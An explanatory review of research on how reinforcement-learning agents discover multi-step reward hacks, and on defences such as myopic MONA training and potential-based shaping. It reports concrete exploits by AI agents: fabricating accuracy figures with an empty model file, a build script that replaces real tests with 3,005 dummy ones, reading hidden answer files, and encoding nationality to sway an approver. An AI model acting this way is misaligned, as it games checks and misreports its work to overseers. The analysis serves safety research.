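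With noise-free approval, the one-step agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from the starting positions where this took the fewest steps. With noisier approval, short-horizon agents failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to succeed. This leaves a range of horizons long enough to solve the task but too short for the exploit, and the range narrows as the approval gets worse. Lindner told Filan that the range was still fairly wide, about 5 to 15 steps, and that noise did less damage than he had expected. He added that random noise is a mild kind of error, and that an overseer with a consistent bias could be a bigger problem.

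Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the exploit better than with very noisy approval.

In a variant with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the configuration. When the exploit required more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent learned it. Larger grids lengthened both the honest task and the exploit, but the overall pattern stayed the same. A developer who does not know about an exploit cannot know how many steps it takes, and would have to choose a conservative horizon.

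#### Training a network, and untraining one

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, with ten runs of each method. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera and MONA learned the intended behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Failure |
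|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they do not come from a new training run, so they do not independently replicate the PPO result.

MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, but it also steers exploration, and either effect could produce these numbers. An agent that gets approval for good first steps will spend more time in the situations they lead to, so it might never have tried the exploit often enough to learn it. To separate the two effects, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the exploit and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it had taken to learn that behaviour from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs and report that all three looked similar. Steering exploration cannot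 explain this result, because the agent started out using the exploit in every episode.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA stops working if the approval depends on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by giving each summary to a frozen decision-maker and using the reward for its decision as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step, so it could no longer learn to cooperate with its later self. But it learned to manipulate the frozen decision-maker by encoding nationality in the tone of the summary, which influenced the decisions and raised the approval.

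They list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table gives the value of "set up" under each one in the five-step example, assuming the agent always exploits a loose checker. For comparison, "work" is worth 1.

| Source of the approval | Value of "set up" |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | 0.9 if the overseer would submit honestly |
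| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | 0.9 if the overseer does not foresee the reward of 2 |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | 1.9 if the forecaster foresees the reward of 2 |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | 0.9 plus the probability that the overseer exploits the checker without realising it |
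| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | 1.9 if the simulator reproduces the loose checker |
| The agent finishes the task for real | 1.9, as in ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second kind, and the test with the frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth. The rest of the range was left to future work.

In a preliminary experiment, Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled trajectories, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best run never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

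This run lasted 1,536 training steps, and no run in the study lasted more than 3,072, while the original runs lasted about a million. Most settings had a single seed. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. One of the classifiers had also learned specifically to recognise the exploit, an advantage that MONA is supposed to do without.

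### Ngo's objection to myopic training

Richard Ngo raised a broader objection in his 2020 post *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. As Filan retold it to Lindner, a person who approves of an action is rating the future they imagine it will lead to. If they misjudge that future, their approval rewards a bad long-term plan even though the agent optimises only one step. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book, and a reader approves of the first paragraph because they imagine a book that will sell well and don't notice that it will be propaganda.

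Lindner accepted that a long-term plan of this kind could be optimal under myopic training, but he doubted that training would lead a model to it. Training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to receive approval, and he thinks a setup will usually look strange to an overseer and score lower than a sensible action.

Filan doubted that small steps help. He imagined an AI that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer expects to be pleased with it, and approves. The next version is slightly stronger and gets slightly more approval. Lindner had no solution within this scenario, but attributed the failure to the overseer, whose approval depended partly on the outcome.

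They agreed that MONA fails when the overseer can predict the high reward but cannot see that the route to it is bad. In the five-step example, this overseer knows that loosening the checker leads to a score of 2 and takes the score as a sign of good work. An overseer who does not foresee the high reward gives no extra approval to the setup, and one who foresees it and understands how the agent would get it disapproves of the setup.

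Lindner thinks this combination is unlikely. Filan suggested a case where it seems natural. The agent sets up a company or a program and tells it to maximise some target, and the overseer can be confident that the target will be met without being able to tell how. The disagreement is mainly about whether such cases are rare. None of the three environments tests this, because in each the approval came from a narrow rule or an exact calculation.

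A second concern is that a model may plan on its own initiative. In a single step, it could reason about its goals and choose an action that commits its later selves to them. MONA gives the model no incentive to do this, but does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues, who trace the concern largely to discussions like Ngo's post, consider it reasonable but do not believe such planning will necessarily happen.

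### When a longer horizon does not produce the exploit

An agent's choice can flip and then flip back as the horizon grows, as it did at the fork with rewards of 50 and −50. Farquhar and colleagues give another example with two three-step paths, where the upper path has a total return of 91 and the lower −91. Lindner told Filan from memory that the rewards were roughly 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower, which add up to the published totals.

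| Horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | upper |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | lower |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | upper |

The agent that looks two steps ahead does worse than the one that looks one step ahead, which chooses correctly by luck.

The same kind of luck can lead a one-step agent into an exploit. Suppose that "set up" in the five-step example earned +0.1 instead of −0.1. With an approval of 1 for both first actions, "set up" would be worth 1.1 and "work" 1. An agent with a horizon of 1 would set up for the immediate reward, then find the checker loose at step 4 and exploit it for the immediate reward there, so it would learn the whole strategy. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this possibility prevents them from proving that MONA rules out any class of exploits. They argue that an exploit an agent finds by accident is much less dangerous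 than one it has been optimised to find, and that such accidents should be rare. Lindner told Filan that they looked for assumptions that would give a theoretical guarantee and found none they were happy with.

In a fourth environment, which the researchers left out of the main results, the longer horizon made no lasting difference. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for every auction, and the winner's reward was its limit minus the price it paid. Each agent was guaranteed to have the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected agents trained with MONA, which learns from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits. They expected agents trained over the whole series to collude by letting whichever had the higher limit win for a penny.

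The agents did try to collude. Some told each other their limits, and some hinted that they would not push hard this round. Others signalled through their bids, opening at 0.0001 if their limit was above average and 0.01 if it was below. Their rewards jumped when they colluded, but they always drifted back to bidding up to the limit. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, which had two agents changing at once and much longer episodes.

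The result is still relevant to setup-then-exploit strategies. Holding back in one auction is worthwhile only if the other agent holds back in return, and that agent was still learning too. A single agent can gradually make its own later exploit more reliable, but here success also depended on the other agent's behaviour. A long enough horizon made collusion worth learning, but was not enough for the agents to keep colluding.

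### The cost in performance

MONA will almost always earn less observed reward than ordinary training because it does not maximise total reward. In the test-writing environment, it earned less reward but wrote better code. However, Farquhar and colleagues chose environments in which the reward had a flaw worth exploiting. Where the reward is sound, a shorter horizon could just reduce performance. The researchers also tried more realistic tasks, but at the time found it very hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at all.

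Two theorems in the paper describe what MONA can achieve in principle. If the approval for an action is the value, under an expert's policy, of the state it leads to, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert's from every state, so it can do better than imitating the expert. If the approval reflects the best possible policy, MONA learns a policy that is just as good.

Both theorems measure success by observed reward. In the five-step example, the policy with the highest observed reward sets up and then exploits, so approval that reflects that policy would teach the agent the exploit. An honest expert's approval would not, because MONA improves on the expert one action at a time, and setting up without exploiting lowers the return from 1 to 0.9. For the same reason, MONA would also miss good strategies that require two unfamiliar actions together.

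A reader of the announcement asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the true score rose during MONA training in both language-model environments, so the agent ended up better than the frozen model it started as. This is a fair comparison with the overseer in the loan task, because both began as the same model. In the coding task, however, only the agent had instructions to program badly, so part of its gain may have come from overcoming those instructions.

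The MONA paper gives AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of a good move that training with MONA would probably have had great difficulty finding. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that it was the best example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move and commentators seemed to grasp it fairly quickly, so strong players might have approved it. Filan thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced would be harder cases, because their merit shows only about ten moves later. Lindner argues more broadly that judging an idea is easier than inventing it. He often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself, and he expects an agent trained on such judgements to become considerably better than its judges.

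In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They see it as useful where the reward is unreliable and people can no longer judge the agent's strategies. How much it would reduce performance there is unknown. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program one move at a time, using a good amateur's value function as the approval, and seeing how much better than the amateur it could become. Lindner called this a great proposal and said open-source versions of AlphaGo would make it feasible.

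## How exploration finds an exploit that needs several steps

A long horizon can make a setup worth learning, but the agent first has to perform the whole exploit in one episode or, with Q-learning, at least try every piece of it.

### The cost of a blind search

Suppose an agent takes each needed action with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An episode then contains a complete $k$-step exploit with probability $0.1^k$, so the agent needs $10^k$ episodes on average to perform it once. That is 10 episodes for a one-step exploit, 1,000 for three steps and a million for six. Each tenfold increase in episodes adds about one step to the longest exploit the agent can expect to find.

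The agent needs far fewer episodes to find the exploit if it is already likely to take the needed actions. The table gives the average number of episodes before the first success.

| Needed actions | Probability 0.1 each | Probability 0.5 each | Probability 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 64 | 1.9 |
| 35 | $10^{35}$ | 34 billion | 40 |

The number of episodes the agent needs to find the exploit varies widely around the average. If it takes each required action with probability 0.1, it has a 63% chance of finding the three-step exploit within 1,000 episodes and a 5% chance of still not having found it after 3,000.

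After the first success, progress can be fast because small gains multiply. If training raises each of the three probabilities from 0.10 to 0.12, the whole sequence becomes 73% more likely. But an agent can also find the strategy by chance and then lose it. In the five-step example, training favours the setup only when the policy already exploits more than 5% of the time.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, state how bad the search can get. They consider deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same effect in the same state, and count the time steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding the best policy. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, some algorithm always succeeds within

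$$T \left\lceil \frac{A^T}{2} \right\rceil$$

time steps, and for every algorithm there is an environment that takes almost exactly this long. In the worst environment, only one of the $A^T$ possible sequences earns a reward. Each failure rules out one sequence and gives no information about the rest, so the agent has to try half of them for an even chance.

With 3 actions and 50 steps, the bound is about $10^{25}$ time steps. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have those dimensions, yet PPO and deep Q-learning both found the best policy for them in under 1.5 million time steps.

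### The effective horizon

To explain this gap, Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". At each step of the episode, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions $m$ times, acting at random after each try until the episode ends. It averages the returns for each sequence, keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and moves on to the next step.

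GORP makes $T$ decisions, each of which takes $A^k m$ episodes of $T$ steps, for a total of $T^2 A^k m$ time steps. Since $m = A^{\log_A m}$, this equals $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

$$H = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy when it looks $k$ steps ahead. This $H$ measures how difficult the search is and is unrelated to the effective horizon of a discount factor, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

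If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, $H$ is roughly $T$ and the search is as hard as in the worst case. If every correct action earns an immediate reward, $H$ is small and barely depends on the length of the episode. $H$ stays just as small if the environment gives all those rewards at the end, because the total after a random continuation is still higher on average when the first action is correct. Delay alone therefore does not make a reward hard to find. The search is hard when a good first action does not raise the average return unless the agent also gets most of the later actions right.

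The five-step example has an effective horizon of 1, the lowest possible. After "set up", a random last action gives a return of 0.9 or 1.9, and after "work" it gives 0 or 1. With one random continuation of each, the setup gets the higher return three times out of four. At step 4, GORP compares a reward of 2 with a reward of 1 and chooses the exploit.

GORP has to look further ahead to find an exploit that needs more steps. Take an episode of four steps with ten actions at each. Every episode earns a reward of 1. One of the ten first actions is a setup that lowers the reward by 0.1, and the exploit then needs one particular action at each of the next three steps. Completing it adds 1 to the reward. A random agent completes the exploit after one setup in a thousand, so the setup has an average return of 0.901, against 1 for the other first actions. GORP avoids the setup when it looks one or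 two steps ahead. It finds the exploit in the fewest episodes, 28,000, when it looks three steps ahead with seven continuations per sequence. This gives an effective horizon of about 3.8, nearly the full length of the episode.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 common benchmark environments: 67 built from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small gridworlds. They listed every state of each one so they could calculate the best policy exactly. In 104 of the 155, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy was optimal. PPO found the best policy within five million time steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

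The bound based on the effective horizon also predicted how many steps PPO needed in each environment much better than the worst-case bound did. Its rank correlation with the actual number of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. It was typically within a factor of 31 of the actual number, while the worst-case bound was off by a factor of 72 billion.

The study used ordinary benchmark rewards and did not look for exploits. Applying its results to exploits is an extrapolation, though a natural one, since the learning rule is the same for both kinds of reward. This extrapolation suggests that standard algorithms will readily learn a setup if clumsy follow-up actions already tend to earn more after it, and will often miss a setup that needs a precise sequence of actions. The theory covers only deterministic environments and leaves out generalisation, which lets a neural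 network apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

### Starting from a policy that knows some of the moves

GORP can continue with any exploration policy, not just a random one, and a good policy shortens the search. In the four-step example, suppose a pretrained policy takes each of the three actions after the setup with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. It then completes the exploit after one setup in eight, which raises the setup's average return to 1.025, above the alternatives. GORP can now find the exploit by looking one step ahead. The effective horizon falls from about 3.8 to about 1.8, and the search shrinks from 28,000 episodes to 280.

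Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of their environments. Some of these policies came from human play and others from training on similar environments. The effective horizon predicted how much pretraining changed PPO's learning time. Three of the other four bounds could not, because they do not depend on the starting policy.

Reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already made sensible commands likely. Without this head start, blind search would never find a useful command, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write $10^{50}$ different ten-token commands. The pretraining data also includes a great deal of writing about software, including how testing tools work and how people have cheated them.

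Earlier reward-hacking experiments mostly trained agents from scratch. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more observed reward while doing worse on the intended outcome, and in some cases that outcome worsened abruptly once capability passed a certain level. Better search is one possible reason, but the experiments did not vary how many steps an exploit needed.

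In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic instead told a pretrained model about reward hacks, either in prompts or by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, notes that the hacking could spread to deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations, and that certain mitigations reduced this. Because the model had been told about the exploits, Anthropic's study does not show how long it would have taken to discover one.

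Later experiments use the same shortcut. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the system prompt tells the model about two hacks: ending the program before any test runs, and writing the expected answers into the code. The 103 programming problems have deliberately wrong tests, so honest code fails. The model therefore doesn't have to search for a hack, and honest code doesn't compete with the hacks for reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) likewise uses prompts or synthetic documents to introduce hacks before 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard coding problems.

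Fine-tuning on examples can also teach a model to hack, at a rate that looks negligible until reinforcement learning increases it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured hacking on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training environment, before training, after fine-tuning on filtered synthetic data, and after reinforcement learning. For one 7-billion-parameter coding model, the rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter general model, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

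### Entropy bonuses and parallel rollouts

Developers also change how much a policy explores during training. An entropy bonus adds a reward for keeping choices spread out. In each state, the agent earns an extra

$$-\beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. For a single decision between actions of known value $q(a)$, the best policy under this bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{q(a)/\beta}$.

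In the five-step example, "set up" is worth 0.9 and "work" is worth 1 until the agent discovers the exploit. Without a bonus, training drives the probability of setting up towards zero. With $\beta = 0.05$, the agent still sets up about 12% of the time, which gives it chances to try the exploit. With $\beta = 0.01$, it sets up less than one time in 20,000.

An entropy bonus can keep a rare action's probability from falling to zero, but it only pushes the policy towards choosing actions uniformly at random, which fails when the exploit needs a long sequence of steps. In a language model, a strong bonus also makes nonsense tokens more likely.

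Running more rollouts in parallel is a less targeted way to find the exploit. If each rollout contains the exploit with probability $p$, at least one of $G$ rollouts contains it with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.01$, going from 16 rollouts per task to 64 raises this from 15% to 47%. For a three-step exploit with probability 0.1 per step, $p = 0.001$, and the same increase in rollouts raises it only from 1.6% to 6.2%.

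In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) made 325 GRPO training runs on programming problems, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of rollouts per problem. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the rollouts hack. Increasing the rollouts per problem from 16 towards 64 could bring the onset earlier, and their natural explanation is that more rollouts make it likelier that one of them contains the rare hack. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as a step with 16, so an earlier onset in steps need not mean that the model found the hack with less computing.

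The 325 runs together produced more than 19.3 million rollouts, about 59,000 per run. If each needed action has a probability of 0.1, an average run has enough rollouts for brute force alone to find an exploit of four or five steps, and all the runs together have enough to find one of about seven.

### How quickly a discovered hack spreads

The clearest measurements of how a hack's starting probability affects training use very simple hacks. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) asked a 1-billion-parameter model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. Each run lasted 100 training steps with a batch size of 128. The table shows how often the model used the word before training and how long the word took to appear in half the responses.

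| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the responses use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no frequency is low enough to be safe, because a rare hack only takes longer to learn. The lowest frequencies are uncertain, since 0.16%, 0.31% and 0.47% would match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples. But the pattern fits the search account. At 0.16%, the word appears in a batch of 128 about once every five steps, and each occurrence makes the next one more likely.

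Using the word takes a single step. If an exploit needed two independent actions, each as rare as "Tuesday", both would occur together about once in 390,000 responses, or once in some 3,000 batches of this size. This is an extrapolation, but it shows why the "no rarity threshold" warning applies less strongly to multi-step exploits than to single words. A run of ordinary length would probably never sample such an exploit, though it could in principle.

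Starting frequency doesn't fully determine the onset either. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach the onset than one with a lower rate, and that repeated runs of the same recipe gave different onset times. The order of the problems also affected the onset. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to choose four orderings for the larger one, which in real training delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. A common standard ordering, from easy problems to hard ones, led to an earlier onset than many alternatives. They tentatively suggest that this is because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few honest solutions succeed and compete with the hack.

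Prime Intellect found a similar effect in a second task, where the model had to follow formatting rules and a hidden reward was given for the word "silver". Hacking became established after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, after 47 steps when it was so easy that every response already succeeded, and after 58 or 77 steps in two versions where the model could steadily improve at it. In the nearly impossible and very easy versions, responses hardly differ in how well they do the task, so the hidden word accounts for most of the difference in reward.

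Longer training does not always increase hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extended its runs on an easier set of coding problems from 400 steps to 800, and the hacking rate and task performance barely changed. The easier problems had slowed and reduced hacking, and the longer runs showed that the reduction was not just a delay. In contrast, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a loophole in the prompts. Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. Its true score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. The researchers leave exploits that span several turns to future work.

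All of these training runs used exploits that fit into one answer. They show how fast a hack spreads once the model has sampled it, and how competition from honest work slows it. We have only a calculation of how the amount of search needed grows with the number of steps. The closest experimental result is from the gridworld of Farquhar and colleagues, where exploits that needed more boxes required a longer horizon.

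### Long exploits by trained models

The evidence on longer exploits comes from evaluations of models after training, when their actions no longer earn training reward. These models can search for an exploit within a single episode. A language-model agent can often read the checker's code and work out what would satisfy it, while a learner that can't do this has to try actions and wait for the score.

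In an example from Thaman, an agent had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it in five stages. It read the script that checks submissions and concluded that the script never loads the trained model. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. Reading the script was the decisive setup step, and the agent used no trial and error after that.

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks of this kind. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base, used an exploit in 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples, did so in 0.6%. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies exploits, but Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their whole post-training. Removing shortcuts from the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative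 drop of 88%, without lowering the success rate.

Agents can also discover a hack over repeated attempts without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. A file containing the solution was hidden in a file system that the models could explore. Three models used the file, often needing several games to find it and then almost always using it again. Their weights did not change, so the reuse came from their memory of the earlier games. Two other models never used the file. In separate tests on three puzzles, most models hacked more often as the puzzles got harder.

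In some evaluation exploits, the agent sets up the exploit in one step and benefits from it in a later one. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent trajectories and found reward hacking in 314 of them, often as a chain of steps. In the most common chains, the agent first gained control of something the evaluation trusted, and later used it to influence the score or make the evaluation pass by default. The first step was almost never an attack on the reward itself. The agents usually did legitimate work before they exploited anything, so checking only the starting state or only the final answer would miss the exploit.

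The longest attempts come from *SWE-Marathon*, which ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 large programming tasks, five times each. The agent took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs and submitted work containing one in 132 runs (10.2%). None of those 132 runs earned any reward. The share of runs with a submitted exploit ranged from zero for one model and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5. These rates are lower bounds because the audit could not detect exploits that left no trace.

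Some exploit attempts ran to 30 steps or more and still used less than half the tokens of honest runs. In one, the agent had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in the programming language Rust. After about 25 steps, it judged that doing the task honestly was infeasible. The verifier restores the original test files before it compiles the code, so the agent wrote a build script that would run after the restoration. The script would wipe the real tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones, enough to meet the requirement of at least 3,000 passing tests. A separate check for tampering set the reward to zero.

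Blind search could not produce an attempt of this length, because if each of 35 needed actions had a probability of 0.1, it would take $10^{35}$ episodes on average to get them all right. An agent that has thought of the plan and carries out each action correctly 95% of the time would complete it about once in six attempts. Not every step in these runs was necessary, so the numbers only illustrate how planning reduces the search to finding one idea.

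In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva cite the break-in as a sign that developers cannot close every loophole in advance, but it does not show what training had taught the agents.

If the *SWE-Marathon* tasks had been training environments, the exploits would have earned no positive credit, because the checks caught all 132. But one exploit method that the checks missed could earn credit and spread. The agents already submitted exploits in 10.2% of runs. In Prime Intellect's training, the word "forgotten" started at a lower rate than that and appeared in over half of responses after 11 training steps. A 40-step exploit would probably spread more slowly, because the model has to complete the whole sequence each time to earn the reward.

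## Rewards for partial progress

Blind search for a six-step exploit takes about a million episodes if the agent takes each needed action with probability 0.1. A reward for each step cuts this to about 60, because the search times for the steps add instead of multiplying. The agent needs 10 episodes on average to find the first step. If it then keeps taking that step, it needs 10 more to find the second, and so on up to the sixth.

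Rewards for partial progress still shorten the search under weaker assumptions. An agent that repeats each learned step only 90% of the time needs about 79 episodes, and an agent that must be rewarded ten times for a step before learning it needs at most about 600. Even a single reward halfway through, after the third step, cuts the search to 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 episodes.

### Where the partial reward leads

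Developers add partial rewards to speed up honest learning, usually without knowing which exploits exist. The effect on an exploit depends on which actions these rewards favour. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.2 to one of the first actions in the five-step example, and the agent always submits after "work" and exploits with probability $p$ after "set up".

| Action that earns the bonus | Value of "work" | Value of "set up" | "Set up" is better when |
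|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | $0.9 + p$ | $p > 0.1$ |
| "set up" | 1 | $1.1 + p$ | always |
| "work" | 1.2 | $0.9 + p$ | $p > 0.3$ |

A bonus for editing test files, meant to encourage good testing, could easily reward the "set up" action. The agent would then loosen the checker for the bonus alone, so the exploit would be available at the last step every time, even if the agent had never used it.

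A bonus on "work" has the opposite effect. The full exploit still earns more than honest work, 1.9 against 1.2, but the agent has to exploit three times as often after a setup before training favours the setup. Only a bonus above 0.9 would make honest work the best strategy. In a longer exploit, rewards for honest progress can make the search take longer than a blind search. If these rewards lower the probability of each of six needed actions from 0.1 to 0.05, the average search grows from a million episodes to 64 million.

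Collecting a partial reward can also be the exploit itself. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), a paper on language models that game their tasks, mentions a boat-racing agent that OpenAI described in 2016. The agent concentrated on collecting rewards at checkpoints and never finished the race.

### Rewards that an agent can collect in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the half of each circle that took it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

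Shaping rewards are extra rewards that guide learning. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle's problem to a road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move along the road earns −1, and the move from the last position to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to every forward move along the road. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the agent earns the most by riding back and forth forever.

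The backward move is a setup action that earns −1 by itself but lets the agent collect the forward reward again. A myopic agent would ride straight to the goal, because it prefers 2 to −1 at every position. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route is better, worth about 103 from the first position compared with about 51 for the endless loop. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the loop is better, worth about 501 compared with about 106 for the direct route.

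A step limit does not remove the problem. If the limit is long enough and rewards are not discounted, the best strategy is to ride back and forth until just before the limit and then go to the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

The loop pays because the agent keeps the bonus for moving forward when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general way to take the bonus back. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each reward the discounted change in potential:

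$$F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

On Klassen's road, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3. These cancel over a lap, so a lap earns −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

Over a whole episode, almost all the extra rewards cancel. For three steps, the discounted sum is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

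Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Such a sum is said to telescope. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, the shaped return from any step $t$ is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

The agent's action at step $t$ cannot change $\Phi(s_t)$, because the agent is already in that state. The value of every action available there falls by the same amount, so $q'^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for every policy $\pi$, and the ranking of actions stays the same. Klassen derives this identity from the equation that defines the optimal values and notes that it holds for any policy. A policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping rewards is therefore nearly optimal without them.

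Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the best policy. Ng and colleagues proved that any change other than this or potential-based shaping can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential.

The cancellation depends on how episodes end. If training stops an episode at a time limit without setting the last state's potential to zero, the agent keeps $\gamma^{T-t+1}\Phi(s_{T+1})$ as an ordinary reward. The agent could then gain by ending episodes in high-potential states, whether or not it had finished the task.

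### The exploit stays optimal

By Ng and colleagues' theorem, the policy that earns the most observed reward stays optimal under shaping, even if that policy is an exploit. The table shows the five-step example with $\gamma = 1$, a potential of 0 at the start and end, and three choices of potential in between. The last column gives the number of times the agent must practise both the exploit and honest work before it rates "set up" above "work", assuming one-step TD learning with a learning rate of 0.1.

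| Potential with a loose checker | Potential with an intact checker | Immediate reward for "set up" | Immediate reward for "work" | Return from the exploit | Return from honest work | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 49 |

The returns are the same in every row. The agent learns the setup at once with a potential that tracks the highest reward still available, while one that tracks honest progress roughly doubles the practice needed. In both cases the agent comes to prefer the exploit if it practises enough.

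With potentials of 2 and 1, the agent can learn to value the setup before it ever exploits. A single setup raises its estimate of the setup's value by $0.1 \times 1.9 = 0.19$, whatever it does at the last step. If it then submits honestly, its shaped reward is $1 - 2 = -1$. This lowers its estimate for "submit" below its estimate for the untried "exploit", which favors trying the exploit next time.

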